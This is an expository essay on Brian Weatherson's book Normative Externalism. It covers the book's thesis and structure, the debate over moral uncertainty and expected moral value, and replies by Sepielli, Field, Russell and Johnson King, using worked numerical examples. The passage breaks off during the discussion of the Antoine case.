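# Brian Weatherson's Normative Externalism (2019): its thesis, its structure and the arguments for it

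## What does the book claim, and how is it organised?

Normative externalism holds that the correct standards for judging actions, beliefs and people apply to a person whether or not she accepts them, knows them, or could reasonably have worked them out. Brian Weatherson's *Normative Externalism* (2019) defends this position for both ethics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge and rational belief). Weatherson argues that it matters whether people do the right thing and believe rationally, but not, in itself, whether they live up to their own principles.

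Many people disagree. Someone who acts against her conscience seems to have gone wrong in some way, even if her conscience was mistaken, and someone who sincerely tried to do right seems to deserve some credit, even if she got it wrong. Normative internalism is the family of views based on these intuitions.

### The thesis and two test cases

On page 1, Weatherson defines normative externalism as the view that "the most important standards" for judging an act, a state of mind or a person typically lie outside the person being judged (quoted in Russell 2020, a review also called *Normative Externalism*). He infers that it can be fair to hold people to standards they do not endorse, and even to standards nobody could reasonably expect them to endorse. On his view, people with bad standards do not necessarily do wrong by breaking them, and there is nothing good about keeping them.

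He rightly calls this position "fairly extreme". As Russell points out, many readers will happily agree that there is no merit in following whatever standards you happen to have, but it is much harder to agree that there is none in following the standards it is *rational* for you to have.

So there are two internalist views to keep apart:

1. The most important thing is that people follow the principles they actually hold.
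2. The most important thing is that people follow the principles it is rational for them to hold.

Weatherson's main example against the first kind of internalism is Maximilien Robespierre, the architect of the French Revolution's Reign of Terror. Robespierre lived by his principles, which meant executing people on what Weatherson calls "incredibly flimsy pretexts". An internalist of the first kind has to say that Robespierre did well on the measure that counts most. The externalist says that he did terrible things, that his sincerity does not count in his favour and that, if anything, it would have been better if he had been more of a hypocrite.

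The case is a much weaker objection to the second view. Weatherson himself thinks Robespierre had ample reason to believe he had ended up on the wrong track. An internalist of the second kind can therefore condemn Robespierre too, because he broke the rule "follow the principles it is rational to accept".

Huckleberry Finn is the reverse case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong and that he ought to turn Jim in. The externalist says that Huck did the right thing and that his belief that it was wrong doesn't make it any worse. The first kind of internalist has to find something bad in what he did. In *Running Risks Morally*, where he tried out much of the ethical argument, Weatherson (2014) counts the intuition about Huck among the standard ones supporting externalism and credits the philosopher Nomy Arpaly with the fullest use of it.

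The second kind of internalist should judge Huck by his evidence. His parents, friends and teachers, the people from whom we usually learn our morals, all tell him that helping a runaway slave is wrong. If that testimony makes it rational for him to think he should turn Jim in, then she too has to fault him. She could answer that what Huck has learned from knowing Jim outweighs that testimony. In that case the rational principles and the correct ones agree, and the example no longer distinguishes her view from the externalist's.

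Weatherson still thinks people should conform to their principles when those principles are good, but "because they are good, not because they are one's own". Field (2020) quotes this line from the book's last pages in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*.

### Two formulations

Weatherson's claim on page 1 is about the *most important* standards. He words what he calls the core idea differently on page 115, at the end of the half on ethics, where he writes that moral norms are "independent" both of a person's opinion about what they are and of the opinion she ought to have. Russell noticed that this is a different claim from the one on page 1.

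The first is a ranking. It leaves room for lesser standards that do track a person's own moral opinions, so long as something else matters more. In the 2014 article Weatherson used exactly this room: he allowed that a man who eats meat while nearly sure that it is wrong is a hypocrite, even if eating meat turns out to be fine. (By the time of the book he had stopped thinking that hypocrisy is a vice.)

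The page-115 version has no ranking, and its strength depends on how one reads "independent". Suppose one moral norm is that people are blameless when they had good reason to think their act permissible. What this norm implies for a given person depends on what she should think about morality. But the norm itself might hold no matter what anyone thinks, or should think, about it, and Russell concludes that it would then count as externalist. On this loose reading, the core idea excludes very little. Even "always follow your own principles" would qualify if it were true regardless of who believed it, which is roughly what Weatherson's opponents think. On the stricter reading, what morality requires of a person never depends on her moral views. This is stronger than the page-1 version because it doesn't allow even minor exceptions. The page-1 version is the safer guide to what Weatherson argues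 for in most of the book.

### Two other externalisms

Philosophers had already used the word "externalism" for several other things, and two of them are close enough to cause confusion.

Motivational externalism is the view in moral psychology that someone can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and feel no inclination to do it. Motivational internalists deny this. Weatherson instead asks which standard applies to her, and one can answer that without knowing how she feels about the standard. In 2014 he said explicitly that he was taking no side in the dispute about motivation.

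The other is externalism about evidence. Many epistemologists hold that a person's evidence consists only of her own mental states, such as how things seem to her, what she feels and what she already believes. Externalists about evidence also count facts about the world around her. Russell reports that Weatherson sides with the externalists, but Weatherson treats this as a separate thesis from normative externalism, and he is right to. Suppose a roulette player has just watched black come up six times and is sure that red is due. Her evidence may be the six spins, or only her experience and memory of them. Either way, red is no more likely than before under the correct rule for weighing that evidence, but more likely under her own rule. The normative externalist judges her belief by the correct rule, which leaves open what her evidence is.

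The terminology is still unsettled. Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, uses "normative internalism" for the thesis that what we ought to do depends on our internal mental states, and lists Weatherson among the critics of the main argument for it. This thesis is closer to the dispute about evidence. A norm such as "if it looks to you as if it is raining, believe that it is raining" depends only on the believer's inner states, but it could still apply to people who have never heard of it or who reject it.

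### Credence, uncertainty and expected moral value

Much of the ethical half is an argument about uncertainty, and it uses the term "credence" for a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads thinks heads and tails equally likely.

A person can be unsure whether an act is wrong because of factual or moral uncertainty. Weatherson illustrates factual uncertainty with a driver who habitually runs red lights. She knows that people matter morally but not whether she will hit one. His example of moral uncertainty is a hesitant meat-eater, who knows that a cow died for his steak but not how much its death matters.

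For factual uncertainty there is a textbook method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the formula: take each possible outcome of an act, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. The sum is the act's expected value, and the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest one. Some philosophers carry the method over to moral uncertainty by putting moral theories in the place of outcomes:

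expected moral value of an act = the sum, over all the theories, of (credence in the theory × value of the act according to that theory)

Say the meat-eater has credence 0.9 in a theory on which steak is permissible, and a little better than tofu because he enjoys it more. He has credence 0.1 in a theory on which eating steak is a grave wrong. Score tofu at 0 on both theories, and steak at +1 on the first and −100 on the second. (The figures are invented, and whether two moral theories can share a scale at all is a real problem.) Then:

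- steak: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = 0.9 − 10 = −9.1
- tofu: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

Tofu wins comfortably, although he is 90 per cent sure that there is nothing wrong with the steak.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls the rule behind this sum "Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness". Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, uses "moral uncertaintism" for the broader idea that people should treat moral uncertainty more or less as they treat factual uncertainty. Weatherson rejects both. In *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, slides for a talk given while the book was forthcoming, Weatherson (2018) says that good people respond to uncertainty about the physical facts, but that in moral matters they respond to the truth rather than to their guesses about it, even reasonable ones. On this view, the probabilities the meat-eater assigns to the two theories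 don't affect whether he may eat the steak; he may if the first theory is true, but not if the second is.

Some of Weatherson's opponents define normative externalism more narrowly than he does. Johnson King (2022), who defends maximizing expected moral value in *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?*, defines it as the view that moral uncertainty is morally irrelevant and that one should simply do what the true theory requires. Weatherson's own definition covers beliefs as well as acts.

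### The plan of the book

The book has an introduction, a part on ethics (chapters 2 to 6), a part on epistemology (chapters 7 to 12) and a short epilogue.

In the introduction, Weatherson defines the view, previews the main arguments, and discusses the letters Descartes exchanged with Princess Elizabeth of Bohemia in the 1640s, presenting Descartes as a distinguished internalist. In Russell's report of the passage, Descartes's good person makes a good-faith effort to do the best she can, and if she does so without wavering, she has no cause to regret what she did. Russell objects to the word "regret" because Descartes wrote "repent". Someone may have nothing to repent of in a blameless act and still have good reason to regret how it turned out.

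Chapter 2 is a survey of the opposition. In it Weatherson distinguishes the varieties of internalism and sets out three motivations for holding one of them:

- Guidance. A standard should be of some use to the person who has to decide, and "do the right thing, whatever that is" looks useless to anyone who doesn't know what the right thing is.
- Recklessness. It seems wrong to do something that might, for all you know, be a serious wrong when you have a safe alternative.
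- Symmetry. Factual uncertainty ought to affect what people do, and moral uncertainty seems similar enough to deserve the same treatment.

The rest of Part I is mostly a reply to these. In chapter 3 Weatherson argues that people's intuitions do not favour symmetry once they look at enough cases. In chapter 4 he argues that symmetry should be rejected even if it is intuitive, because a consistent defender would have to extend it to every kind of ignorance, including ignorance of what one's own principles require. In chapter 5, on blame, he denies that ignorance of morality is often an excuse. Chapter 6 covers the remaining questions: whether hypocrisy is a vice, whether internalists have a special problem in comparing values across moral theories (he thinks everyone has it), and which parts of his own view are central.

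Part II begins with level-crossing principles, which tie the rationality of a belief to the rationality of thinking that belief rational. In chapter 7 Weatherson rejects them in favour of Change Evidentialism, on which a rational attitude to a claim need not change until the evidence for or against that claim does. The obvious objection comes from higher-order evidence, such as learning that you are too tired to think straight, and he answers it in chapter 8. Without level-crossing principles, some reasoning that looks circular seems to become legitimate, so in chapter 9 he goes through the kinds of circularity and argues that each is either harmless or not licensed by his view. In chapter 10 he defends epistemic akrasia, arguing that it can be rational to believe something while also believing that it is irrational to believe it. In chapter 11 he argues against the idea that once you have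 made a judgment, the fact that you made it replaces the evidence you based it on. In chapter 12 he proposes that people who disagree should pool their evidence instead of averaging their conclusions.

In the epilogue, Weatherson revisits the main theme and compares the resulting picture with other "tragic" views in philosophy. The book also has a supplementary list of the ninety-one examples it discusses.

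Ethicists and epistemologists usually conduct these debates separately. Weatherson puts them in one book because internalists run into the same two difficulties in both fields. First, it is hard to see what Robespierre or the roulette player gains by living up to bad principles. Second, a regress starts when people are unsure what their own principles require. Weatherson writes in a footnote to *Running Risks Morally* that, having raised much the same regress objection to internalists in epistemology, he came to focus on normative internalism in general and not just on its moral form.

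The ethical half also depends more directly on the epistemological half. An internalist who retreats from "follow your principles" to "follow the principles it is rational for you to hold" must explain what makes a principle rational to hold. If it only has to fit with everything else the person believes, a sufficiently consistent fanatic's principles will count as rational. If the evidence must really support it, regardless of what the person thinks of that evidence, then she is already being judged by a standard she may not accept.

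## Why does the book deny that moral uncertainty should change what one does?

Weatherson first worked out his answer in the 2014 article *Running Risks Morally*, which responds to the objection that if a person's moral doubts make no difference to what she ought to do, externalists can't condemn moral recklessness, i.e. knowingly risking a serious wrong. Weatherson accepts this because he thinks moral recklessness is not itself a wrong. He admits that his view is counterintuitive, and he spends most of the article attacking the comparison that makes it seem so.

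### Carla, Martha and the "Might" Argument

Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is pretty sure it holds sweetener, but last week she had arsenic in a similar bottle, and she isn't certain she threw it out. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu, and would prefer the steak. After reading the relevant biology and philosophy, she has concluded that eating meat is permissible, though she has the doubts anyone should have about a philosophical conclusion.

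Both women are right, since the bottle holds sweetener and, in the story, eating meat is permissible. Weatherson sets up the cases this way so that the women can be accused only of recklessness. Each has a safe option, and her only reason to take it would be to hedge against a possibility she thinks unlikely. He thinks that Carla does something seriously wrong if she pours in the syrup, but that Martha does nothing wrong if she orders the steak.

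Anyone who wants to condemn Martha for the risk she takes needs something like what Weatherson calls the "Might" Argument (he runs it for abortion as well):

1. Eating steak might be morally wrong for Martha.
2. Eating vegetables is definitely permissible for her.
3. *Missing premise*
4. So Martha should not eat the steak.

He compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should believe in God because he might exist and the stakes are infinite. Just as you can reject the wager and still believe in God, you can reject the "Might" Argument and still be a vegetarian because of what happens to the cow.

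The simplest way to fill the gap is a principle Weatherson calls ProbWrong: if one of two options might be wrong and the other is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. But nobody who is certain of ProbWrong can coherently have ordinary moral doubts. Suppose Martha is certain of it, 95 per cent sure that eating steak is permissible, and certain that eating tofu is, and that she knows all this about herself. ProbWrong then implies that eating steak is wrong for her, because she thinks it might be. She can work that out, so she ought to be certain that eating steak is wrong, which contradicts her being 95 per cent sure that it's permissible. To be coherent, she must be completely certain either that it's permissible or that it isn't. But the question is hard, and someone can coherently be unsure of the answer.

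The obvious repair is to replace one of the two "wrongs" with another word. Ted Lockhart, who wrote an early book in favour of hedging, holds roughly that it is *irrational* to do what might be wrong when you have a safe alternative. Martha can doubt that steak is wrong while being certain that ordering it is irrational, which removes the contradiction. Weatherson thinks "not immoral, but irrational" is the wrong verdict on her, but he doesn't try to refute every repair of this kind, which he likens to a game of Whack-a-Mole. Instead, he attacks the analogy with Carla.

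So refuting the "Might" Argument achieves less than it seems to. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, rejects it too, because "might be wrong" leaves out how wrong the act might be and what counts in its favour. Someone who maximises expected moral value considers both, so she loses nothing by giving up ProbWrong.

### Bruce and the art gallery

Weatherson offers a rival analogy about self-interest. Bruce is almost certain that a person's welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, and he is right. But he gives a little credence to John Stuart Mill's view that "higher" pleasures, such as those of art, are worth more than "lower" ones. Tonight he can go to a gallery or play video games with his friends, and he would enjoy the games more. Weatherson thinks it is perfectly rational for Bruce to play the games, as he does, although it would be irrational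 for him to risk putting arsenic in his own cake.

To explain the difference, Weatherson separates two readings of the rule "don't risk your welfare for nothing". On the first, the rule forbids you to risk the things that welfare really consists of, as you would by eating arsenic. On the second, it forbids you to risk anything that might, for all you know, be part of welfare. Bruce breaks the rule only on the second reading, which Weatherson finds much less plausible. He thinks Martha is in Bruce's position, not Carla's. She knows what her dinner involves, as Bruce knows what his evening involves, and each is unsure only about its value.

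The example is weaker than it first seems, because with many choices of numbers a hedger would also send Bruce to the video games. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gallery scores 8, the games score 10, and Bruce has credence 0.1 in Mill's view. If higher pleasures count double on that view, the gallery's expected value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 16 = 8.8, which is still below the games' 10. Higher pleasures would have to count more than three and a half times as much before a hedger chose the gallery. A proper test of hedging needs a case where Bruce has a lot to lose if Mill is right, and there it is much less obvious that he can rationally ignore the possibility.

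### Moral fetishism

Weatherson's deeper point is about motives. Bruce would have less fun at the gallery and wouldn't learn anything, so he could only be going because it might be good for him. That means he wants his own welfare, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds this perverse, since a healthy person wants friends and good health, not some unknown thing called welfare.

He thinks the same about Martha. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and she doesn't have to, since eating meat is permissible in the story. To turn down the steak, she would have to "care about morality as such".

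The philosopher Michael Smith had called this kind of motive a fetish in 1994, while arguing for a different conclusion. He distinguished two ways of wanting to do right, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*. Someone who wants to do right *de re* wants to do particular things that are in fact right, such as telling her friend the truth or getting a child out of a river, while someone who wants to do right *de dicto* wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If both were convinced that honesty has no moral importance, the first might well still want to be honest, but the second would immediately lose her reason to be. Smith objected to people who care *only* about doing right *de dicto*, because a good person who dives into the river is moved by the child in it.

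Weatherson uses this point in his reply to an example from the philosopher D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A is a moral catastrophe. Frank picks plan A because it means slightly less paperwork. His choice looks terrible, and Moller thinks this is because Frank has ignored a moral risk.

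Weatherson asks why the four object. If they know something about what plan A will do to people, Frank is ignoring a factual risk, and everyone agrees that he shouldn't. So suppose that everyone knows all the facts, including that plan A violates Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, the demand to act only on principles you could will everyone to follow). The four are Kantians and think that acts are wrong because they violate it; the others disagree. Weatherson thinks this disagreement shouldn't matter to Frank "one whit". His view is most appealing here, since it's hard to imagine a decent person changing her plans because Kant's theory has gained support in philosophy journals.

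But Sepielli argues that hedging doesn't require a fetish. Someone with credence 0.5 that animal suffering matters can be moved by the suffering itself, only less strongly than if she were sure. People act on unsure judgments all the time. You might drive to a shop because there's a decent chance it's open, without believing that it is. Smith himself later wrote that the force of a moral judgment depends on how confident the person is as well as on how much she thinks is at stake, and he did not regard unsure judgments as any more fetishistic. If you asked Martha why she ordered the tofu, she would probably say that steak might be wrong, and would not mention the cow. Sepielli says this is because mentioning only the cow would suggest a conviction she doesn't have.

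Weatherson gives a partial answer elsewhere in the article, in an example he adapts from Lara Buchak. Annie gets evidence that makes it slightly more likely that her brother did something horrible, but she can go on valuing their relationship just as much as before. So a change in your credence about what is valuable need not change what you value. That is true, but Sepielli has the stronger argument on this point, because he only needs it to be *possible* for a person with doubts about cows to care somewhat about cows. Plenty of hesitant meat-eaters seem to care in this way, since they find the slaughterhouse itself upsetting, and not just the thought that they may have broken a rule.

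### Which risks still count

Weatherson's denial is limited, since he allows several related kinds of doubt to matter. A good person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free-riding. These are "thick" moral properties, which describe an act as well as judging it, and wanting to avoid them is not a fetish. For example, it might be cowardly to eat meat from an animal you wouldn't be willing to kill yourself. Weatherson grants that this possibility is a reason against eating it, but a weak one, since the vice is fairly minor and eating meat probably isn't an instance of it.

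Sepielli replies that "murder" is a thick term too. A person unsure about abortion may be trying to avoid murder, and no one can lightly override that reason.

Doubts about souls also count. Suppose you think killing is wrong because it kills something with a soul, and you think there is a real chance that cows have souls. Weatherson says that if you eat meat anyway, you are being immoral, on a par with people who endanger others. He leaves open how many actual worries about meat and abortion are of this kind, because he has no good evidence.

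The example depends on Martha knowing exactly what happened to the cow and being unsure only whether it matters. Few people can be like her. Many who worry about meat wonder how much a cow can feel, which is at least partly a question of fact, so even on Weatherson's view they may have to take the risk seriously.

Acts of conscience are a harder case for Weatherson. People sometimes deserve praise for making a large sacrifice because it's the right thing to do, even though they can't explain why it's right. Weatherson has to say that they are really motivated by whatever makes the act right, even though they would describe their motive differently. He concedes that this is "not optimal".

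### Guilt and shame

Weatherson (2019) relies less heavily on one analogy than he once did. In the third chapter, *Against Symmetry*, he collects several intuitive differences between moral and factual uncertainty.

One difference is how people should feel about their past failings. The 2014 article illustrates this with two examples. Hannah takes her spouse to a nice restaurant for their anniversary. She has no reason to expect trouble, but the restaurant has had a bad delivery, and her spouse gets very sick. Hannibal, whom Weatherson borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, is a father in the 1950s with the sexist attitudes of his time. He saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, so she can't afford to go.

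Both later see their mistake. Hannah should feel bad for her spouse, but she has no reason to blame herself. Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, no matter how sincere he was or how many of his neighbours agreed with him.

This is also Weatherson's answer to people who say that moral recklessness is wrong only in a "subjective" sense, relative to what the person believes. Hannah and Hannibal both made things objectively worse, and both acted well relative to what they believed, so those two standards alone would not distinguish them. Weatherson concludes that there is another kind of wrongness, for which not knowing about the fish is an excuse but failing to see that daughters matter as much as sons is not.

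The two cases also differ in another way, though. Hannah had no warning, whereas Hannibal lived with his daughter and could see what she was capable of. If Hannah had noticed a filthy kitchen and chosen not to think about it, she should reproach herself too. An internalist who judges people by what it is rational for them to believe can say that Hannibal also ignored warning signs.

Besides, Hannibal isn't uncertain about anything. A second father might half suspect that he is being unfair to his daughter and go ahead because it's cheaper. He would seem worse than Hannibal, and the internalist could easily explain why by saying that he took a moral risk. Weatherson would need a different explanation, such as how little the man cares about his daughter.

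### Jackson cases

The next difference concerns safe options. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. One will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, and she can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy scores a cure at +100, partial relief at +90 and death at −100, with even odds on the two mystery drugs:

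- either mystery drug: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- the safe drug: 90

She should obviously prescribe the safe drug, even though she *knows* it isn't the best one. On these figures, gambling would make sense only if she were more than 95 per cent sure which drug was the cure.

If moral uncertainty worked in the same way, there should be moral versions of this case, in which a person ought to choose an option she knows is not the best because each alternative might be a moral disaster. Weatherson resists this with an example that Russell reports. A woman's friend wants a mid- to late-term abortion, and the woman doesn't know whether such abortions are morally like killing a three-year-old. She can help her friend, turn her in to the authorities, or do nothing.

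Suppose, again with invented figures, that helping the friend scores +10 if the abortion is permissible and −100 if it is like murder, that turning her in scores −100 and +10 respectively, and that doing nothing scores −5 either way. If the woman thinks the two views equally likely, the expected moral value of helping is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Turning her friend in also comes to −45, and doing nothing comes to −5, so the hedger advises her to do nothing.

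Weatherson thinks this is wrong. The woman should help her friend if the abortion is permissible and turn her in if it is like murder, so in neither case should she do nothing.

This point has some force. It is not admirable to tell a friend, "Either you need my help or you are about to commit murder, so I'm staying out of it." But readers come to the case with views about abortion, and those who are confident that helping is right will find doing nothing shabby whatever they think about moral uncertainty. It's hard to know whether they are responding to their views about abortion or their views about uncertainty.

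Field (2019), in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that moral Jackson cases are possible. In one of Field's examples, a doctor has a patient who feels that his healthy left leg isn't his and wants her to amputate it. She knows that patients like him often try to amputate the limb themselves and botch it. If his autonomy matters most, she should amputate. If avoiding harm matters most, she should refuse and keep him under surveillance. Either choice is very bad if she has the priorities wrong. She can also refer him for psychiatric therapy, which probably won't cure him but should relieve some of the symptoms.

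Here the cautious option looks sensible, and the case is a real difficulty for Weatherson. He might answer that therapy is attractive for other reasons: it does some good, it rules nothing out, and it shows some respect for both of the values that Tanishka is torn between. (The numbers in Field's general model of a Jackson case also need adjusting. With the safe option at 0 and the others at +100 or −100, all three have the same expected value at even odds. The disaster has to be worse than the success is good, or the safe option has to do some good.)

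Field's best argument is that Martha and Carla differ in much more than the kind of uncertainty they face. Some purely factual risks are also acceptable. Few people think that someone shouldn't drive to an art gallery for pleasure, even though she takes a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. Martha risks doing wrong by eating one meal, and she is about 90 per cent sure that it isn't wrong, whereas the doctor has no idea which drug is the poison.

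The intuition shifts when these details change. If Martha is deciding about a lifetime of meat and dairy products, her doubts seem to matter more. If she suspects that wishful thinking has influenced her, or is 90 per cent sure only because she never bothered to read anything, ordering the steak looks worse. These variations show that the original pair is a poor test. A better one would hold the stakes, the credence and the quality of the evidence fixed, and vary only the kind of uncertainty. The variations don't prove that moral risks count, however, because an externalist can say that they reveal laziness or self-deception.

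Field also takes up the worry that moral caution would paralyse reformers. Rosa Parks acted against the dominant opinion around her, so if disagreement should have made her unsure, she seems to have been reckless. Field replies that the defenders of segregation were biased, so their disagreement should not have shaken her, and that she had good evidence for her view. A hedger can add that giving in risked wrongdoing too. If Parks had been only 80 per cent sure that segregation was unjust, there would have been an 80 per cent chance, by her own estimate, that complying meant going along with an injustice.

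### Motive and the truth of a rule

In chapter 3 Weatherson also extends the fetishism argument. He claims that moral ignorance, unlike factual ignorance, leads to bad action only when combined with a motive people shouldn't have, the desire to do what is right whatever that is. Huckleberry Finn cares more about Jim than about doing what he ought, so his false moral belief doesn't lead him to act badly. A factual mistake can cause harm without that motive. If Carla's bottle had held arsenic, she could have poisoned everyone at the fundraiser while acting only from kindness.

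Sepielli thinks that even if hedging requires an unattractive motive, it doesn't follow that people shouldn't hedge. A man who donates a kidney to impress his boss has a poor motive, and the donation may earn him no moral credit, but that doesn't make it wrong. It would be odder still for someone to reason, "If I followed this rule I'd have a bad motive, so I'll follow another one."

It is also not clear that the motive is so bad. Smith was criticizing a person who cares only about doing right. Someone could instead respond directly to other people's needs when she knows what matters, and rely on a general wish to do right when she doesn't. Sepielli argues that if she can't tell which moral theory is true and won't hedge, she has to take a "leap of faith", which is hardly a nobler motive.

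Weatherson's argument works better against some of his other opponents. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness (the strength of the reasons for an option) as the default under moral uncertainty. They define the more "appropriate" of two options as the one a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs would prefer. That makes the agent's motives part of the standard. If being conscientious means wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, Weatherson can deny that a good person is conscientious in this sense and ask why anyone should care what such an agent would prefer.

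Sepielli's strongest counterexample is moral inquiry. Sometimes the right response to a hard moral question is to think about it more. Weatherson agrees, and says that people who do this are trying to reconcile their values and need not be pursuing rightness as such. But that only explains how people can inquire without fetishism. Sepielli wants to know why *uncertainty* is a reason to inquire. Nutritionists who happen to be right about the health effects of a fatty acid should still do more research if nobody has established those effects. Similarly, it seems that Martha should sometimes think harder about meat simply because the question is difficult, even though she already has the right answer. Weatherson can easily explain why people with false moral views should think again, but he can't easily explain why Martha should.

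Sepielli wants rules about moral uncertainty mainly because people need guidance when they don't know which moral theory is true. The likeness between Martha and Carla was never his main argument.

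## Can people be guided and judged by standards they do not know?

Weatherson offers no rule for people who don't know which moral theory is true. He argues that his opponents can't offer one that works for everybody either, and that a standard can apply to people who can't use it.

### Zania and the pranksters

In one of the book's examples, Zania has to decide whether to prank Vicky. Some pranksters have told her that if she doesn't, they will prank Vicky anyway, along with 100 other people. Pranking Vicky would have the best consequences. But it might involve using her as a mere means to protect the others, which is wrong on many non-consequentialist theories even when it does more good than harm. Zania knows the facts, but she doesn't know which theory to believe.

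Russell reports that Weatherson finds the case easy. On Weatherson's view, the agent should prank Vicky if consequentialism is true and shouldn't if the rival theory is true, "and that's all there is to say about this case."

Russell complains that this gives Zania no guidance. He compares it to an old man's advice to Mookie in Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, which is always to do the right thing. Later Mookie has to choose between letting an angry mob attack Sal, the owner of the local pizzeria, and turning the mob on the pizzeria. He throws a trash can through the window, and the mob wrecks the place but leaves Sal and his son alone. Russell thinks Mookie probably did the right thing, but the old man's advice was no use to him.

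Johnson King makes a similar point with an example from Allan Gibbard. "Buy low, sell high" isn't a plan for an investor who can't tell when prices have peaked. Similarly, Zania can't plan to follow the true moral theory if she can't tell which one it is.

Weatherson denies that his view offers no guidance, and he has a point. Normative externalism isn't a moral theory, so nobody should expect it to settle whether to prank Vicky. Zania can still think about what the prank would do to Vicky and how much it matters to spare the others. But she may do all that and still not know what to do when she has to decide. Maximising expected moral value would give her a way to choose at that stage, while Weatherson offers nothing further.

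### The regress

In the 2014 article, Weatherson replies that rules for handling moral doubt run into the same trouble, because people can doubt those rules too. He imagines a woman with four options. Option A is the right one, but she is convinced that it would be horrible, so she chooses among the other three. She divides her credence between three moral theories, which score the options as follows. (A score of 0 or more means that the option is permissible on that theory.)

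| Option | Theory X (credence 0.5) | Theory Y (0.1) | Theory Z (0.4) | Probability of being permissible | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

The last figure is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −1. The article mistakenly has −2, but D comes out best either way.

She turns to philosophers for help. Lockhart advises doing whatever is most likely to be permissible, so she should choose B. Sepielli advises maximising expected moral value, so she should choose D. Each rule ranks the other's choice last. She could try to work out which rule is right, but that is as hard as the moral question she started with. She decides never to do what any plausible rule ranks last, so she chooses C.

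Lockhart and Sepielli both have to say that she should not have done that, although she thought carefully about how to handle her doubts and acted on her conclusion. They are then judging her by a rule that she considered in good faith and didn't adopt. If they say that C was right for her because she had settled on the compromise, they give up their own rules, and she might come to doubt the compromise as well. Weatherson concludes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". Since everyone must hold people to some standard those people might reject, he would rather that standard concerned what is really valuable than the technicalities of moral uncertainty.

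This is a good reply to anyone who demands a rule that every person can use, whatever she doubts, but not everyone who wants guidance demands that much. Zania may not know whether consequentialism is true but still be fairly confident about how to weigh one risk against another. A rule that helps her is worth having even if it doesn't help the woman in Weatherson's story. The regress shows that every view eventually stops offering guidance, but externalism seems to stop much sooner.

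### Counting externalism as one more possibility

Johnson King approaches the same problem from the opposing view. She thinks people should probably maximise expected moral value, but she isn't certain and gives some credence to externalism. This raises the question of whether she can apply her rule to her own doubts about it.

She starts with a simple case of three moral theories and three acts:

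| | Act A1 | Act A2 | Act A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.2) | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Theory 3 (credence 0.2) | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Expected moral value | 7.2 | 5.2 | 12.4 |

Now suppose the person choosing has credence 0.95 that she should maximise expected moral value, 0.025 that she should follow the moral theory she finds most likely (here Theory 1), and 0.025 in externalism. To weigh these views, she needs to know how good each act is on each of them. A3 is worth 12.4 if she should maximise expected moral value and 2 if she should follow the theory she finds most likely. But if externalism is true, A3 is worth whatever it is worth on the true moral theory, and she doesn't know which theory that is. The same problem arises for every other act, so she can't work out any totals.

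She could fill each blank with a range. A3 is worth between 2 and 50, which puts its total between 11.88 and 13.08, above the other two. But the ranges can overlap. If A3 scored 25 on Theory 3 instead of 50, its total would lie between 7.13 and 7.705, while A1's would lie between 7.14 and 7.34, so she couldn't rank them.

Johnson King's solution is to split externalism into several possibilities: that externalism and Theory 1 are both true, that externalism and Theory 2 are both true, and so on. The credence in each is the credence in externalism times the credence in the moral theory. For A3, the sum is then:

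- maximising: 0.95 × 12.4 = 11.78
- following the favourite theory: 0.025 × 2 = 0.05
- externalism and Theory 1: 0.015 × 2 = 0.03
- externalism and Theory 2: 0.005 × 6 = 0.03
- externalism and Theory 3: 0.005 × 50 = 0.25

That makes 12.14. The paper prints 11.88, which is the bottom of the earlier range. A1 comes to 7.27 and A2 to 5.17, so A3 wins.

The three externalist lines add up to 0.31, which is 0.025 × 12.4, so her credence in externalism contributes as much as the same credence in maximising would. She could move all 0.95 from maximising to externalism and every total would stay the same. Johnson King concludes that maximisers can hear arguments for externalism and then carry on as before.

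The result depends on two assumptions. Johnson King treats externalism as probabilistically independent of the moral theories, though she admits she isn't sure it is. She also has to leave out any theory to which the person gives no credence. She concedes that this is unfair to externalists, who think people should do what the true theory requires even if they have never considered it. But she argues that nobody who decides by weighing credences can take account of a possibility with credence zero.

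That describes the method fairly, but it leaves out the cases externalists care about most. A fanatic who is certain of his principles gives the true theory no credence, so splitting up externalism will never give him a reason to stop. The argument also doesn't really answer the regress. Johnson King shows that a maximiser can handle doubts about maximising by maximising, but the woman who chose C didn't accept that way of handling them.

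### Antoine and the internalist's dilemma

Antoine is the book's example of someone with terrible principles. He considers a prankster whose threat is much like those Zania faces, and concludes that the prankster should be killed. He also believes that his evidence supports this conclusion. Suppose the conclusion fits perfectly with his other beliefs and his moral intuitions. What should an internalist say about him?

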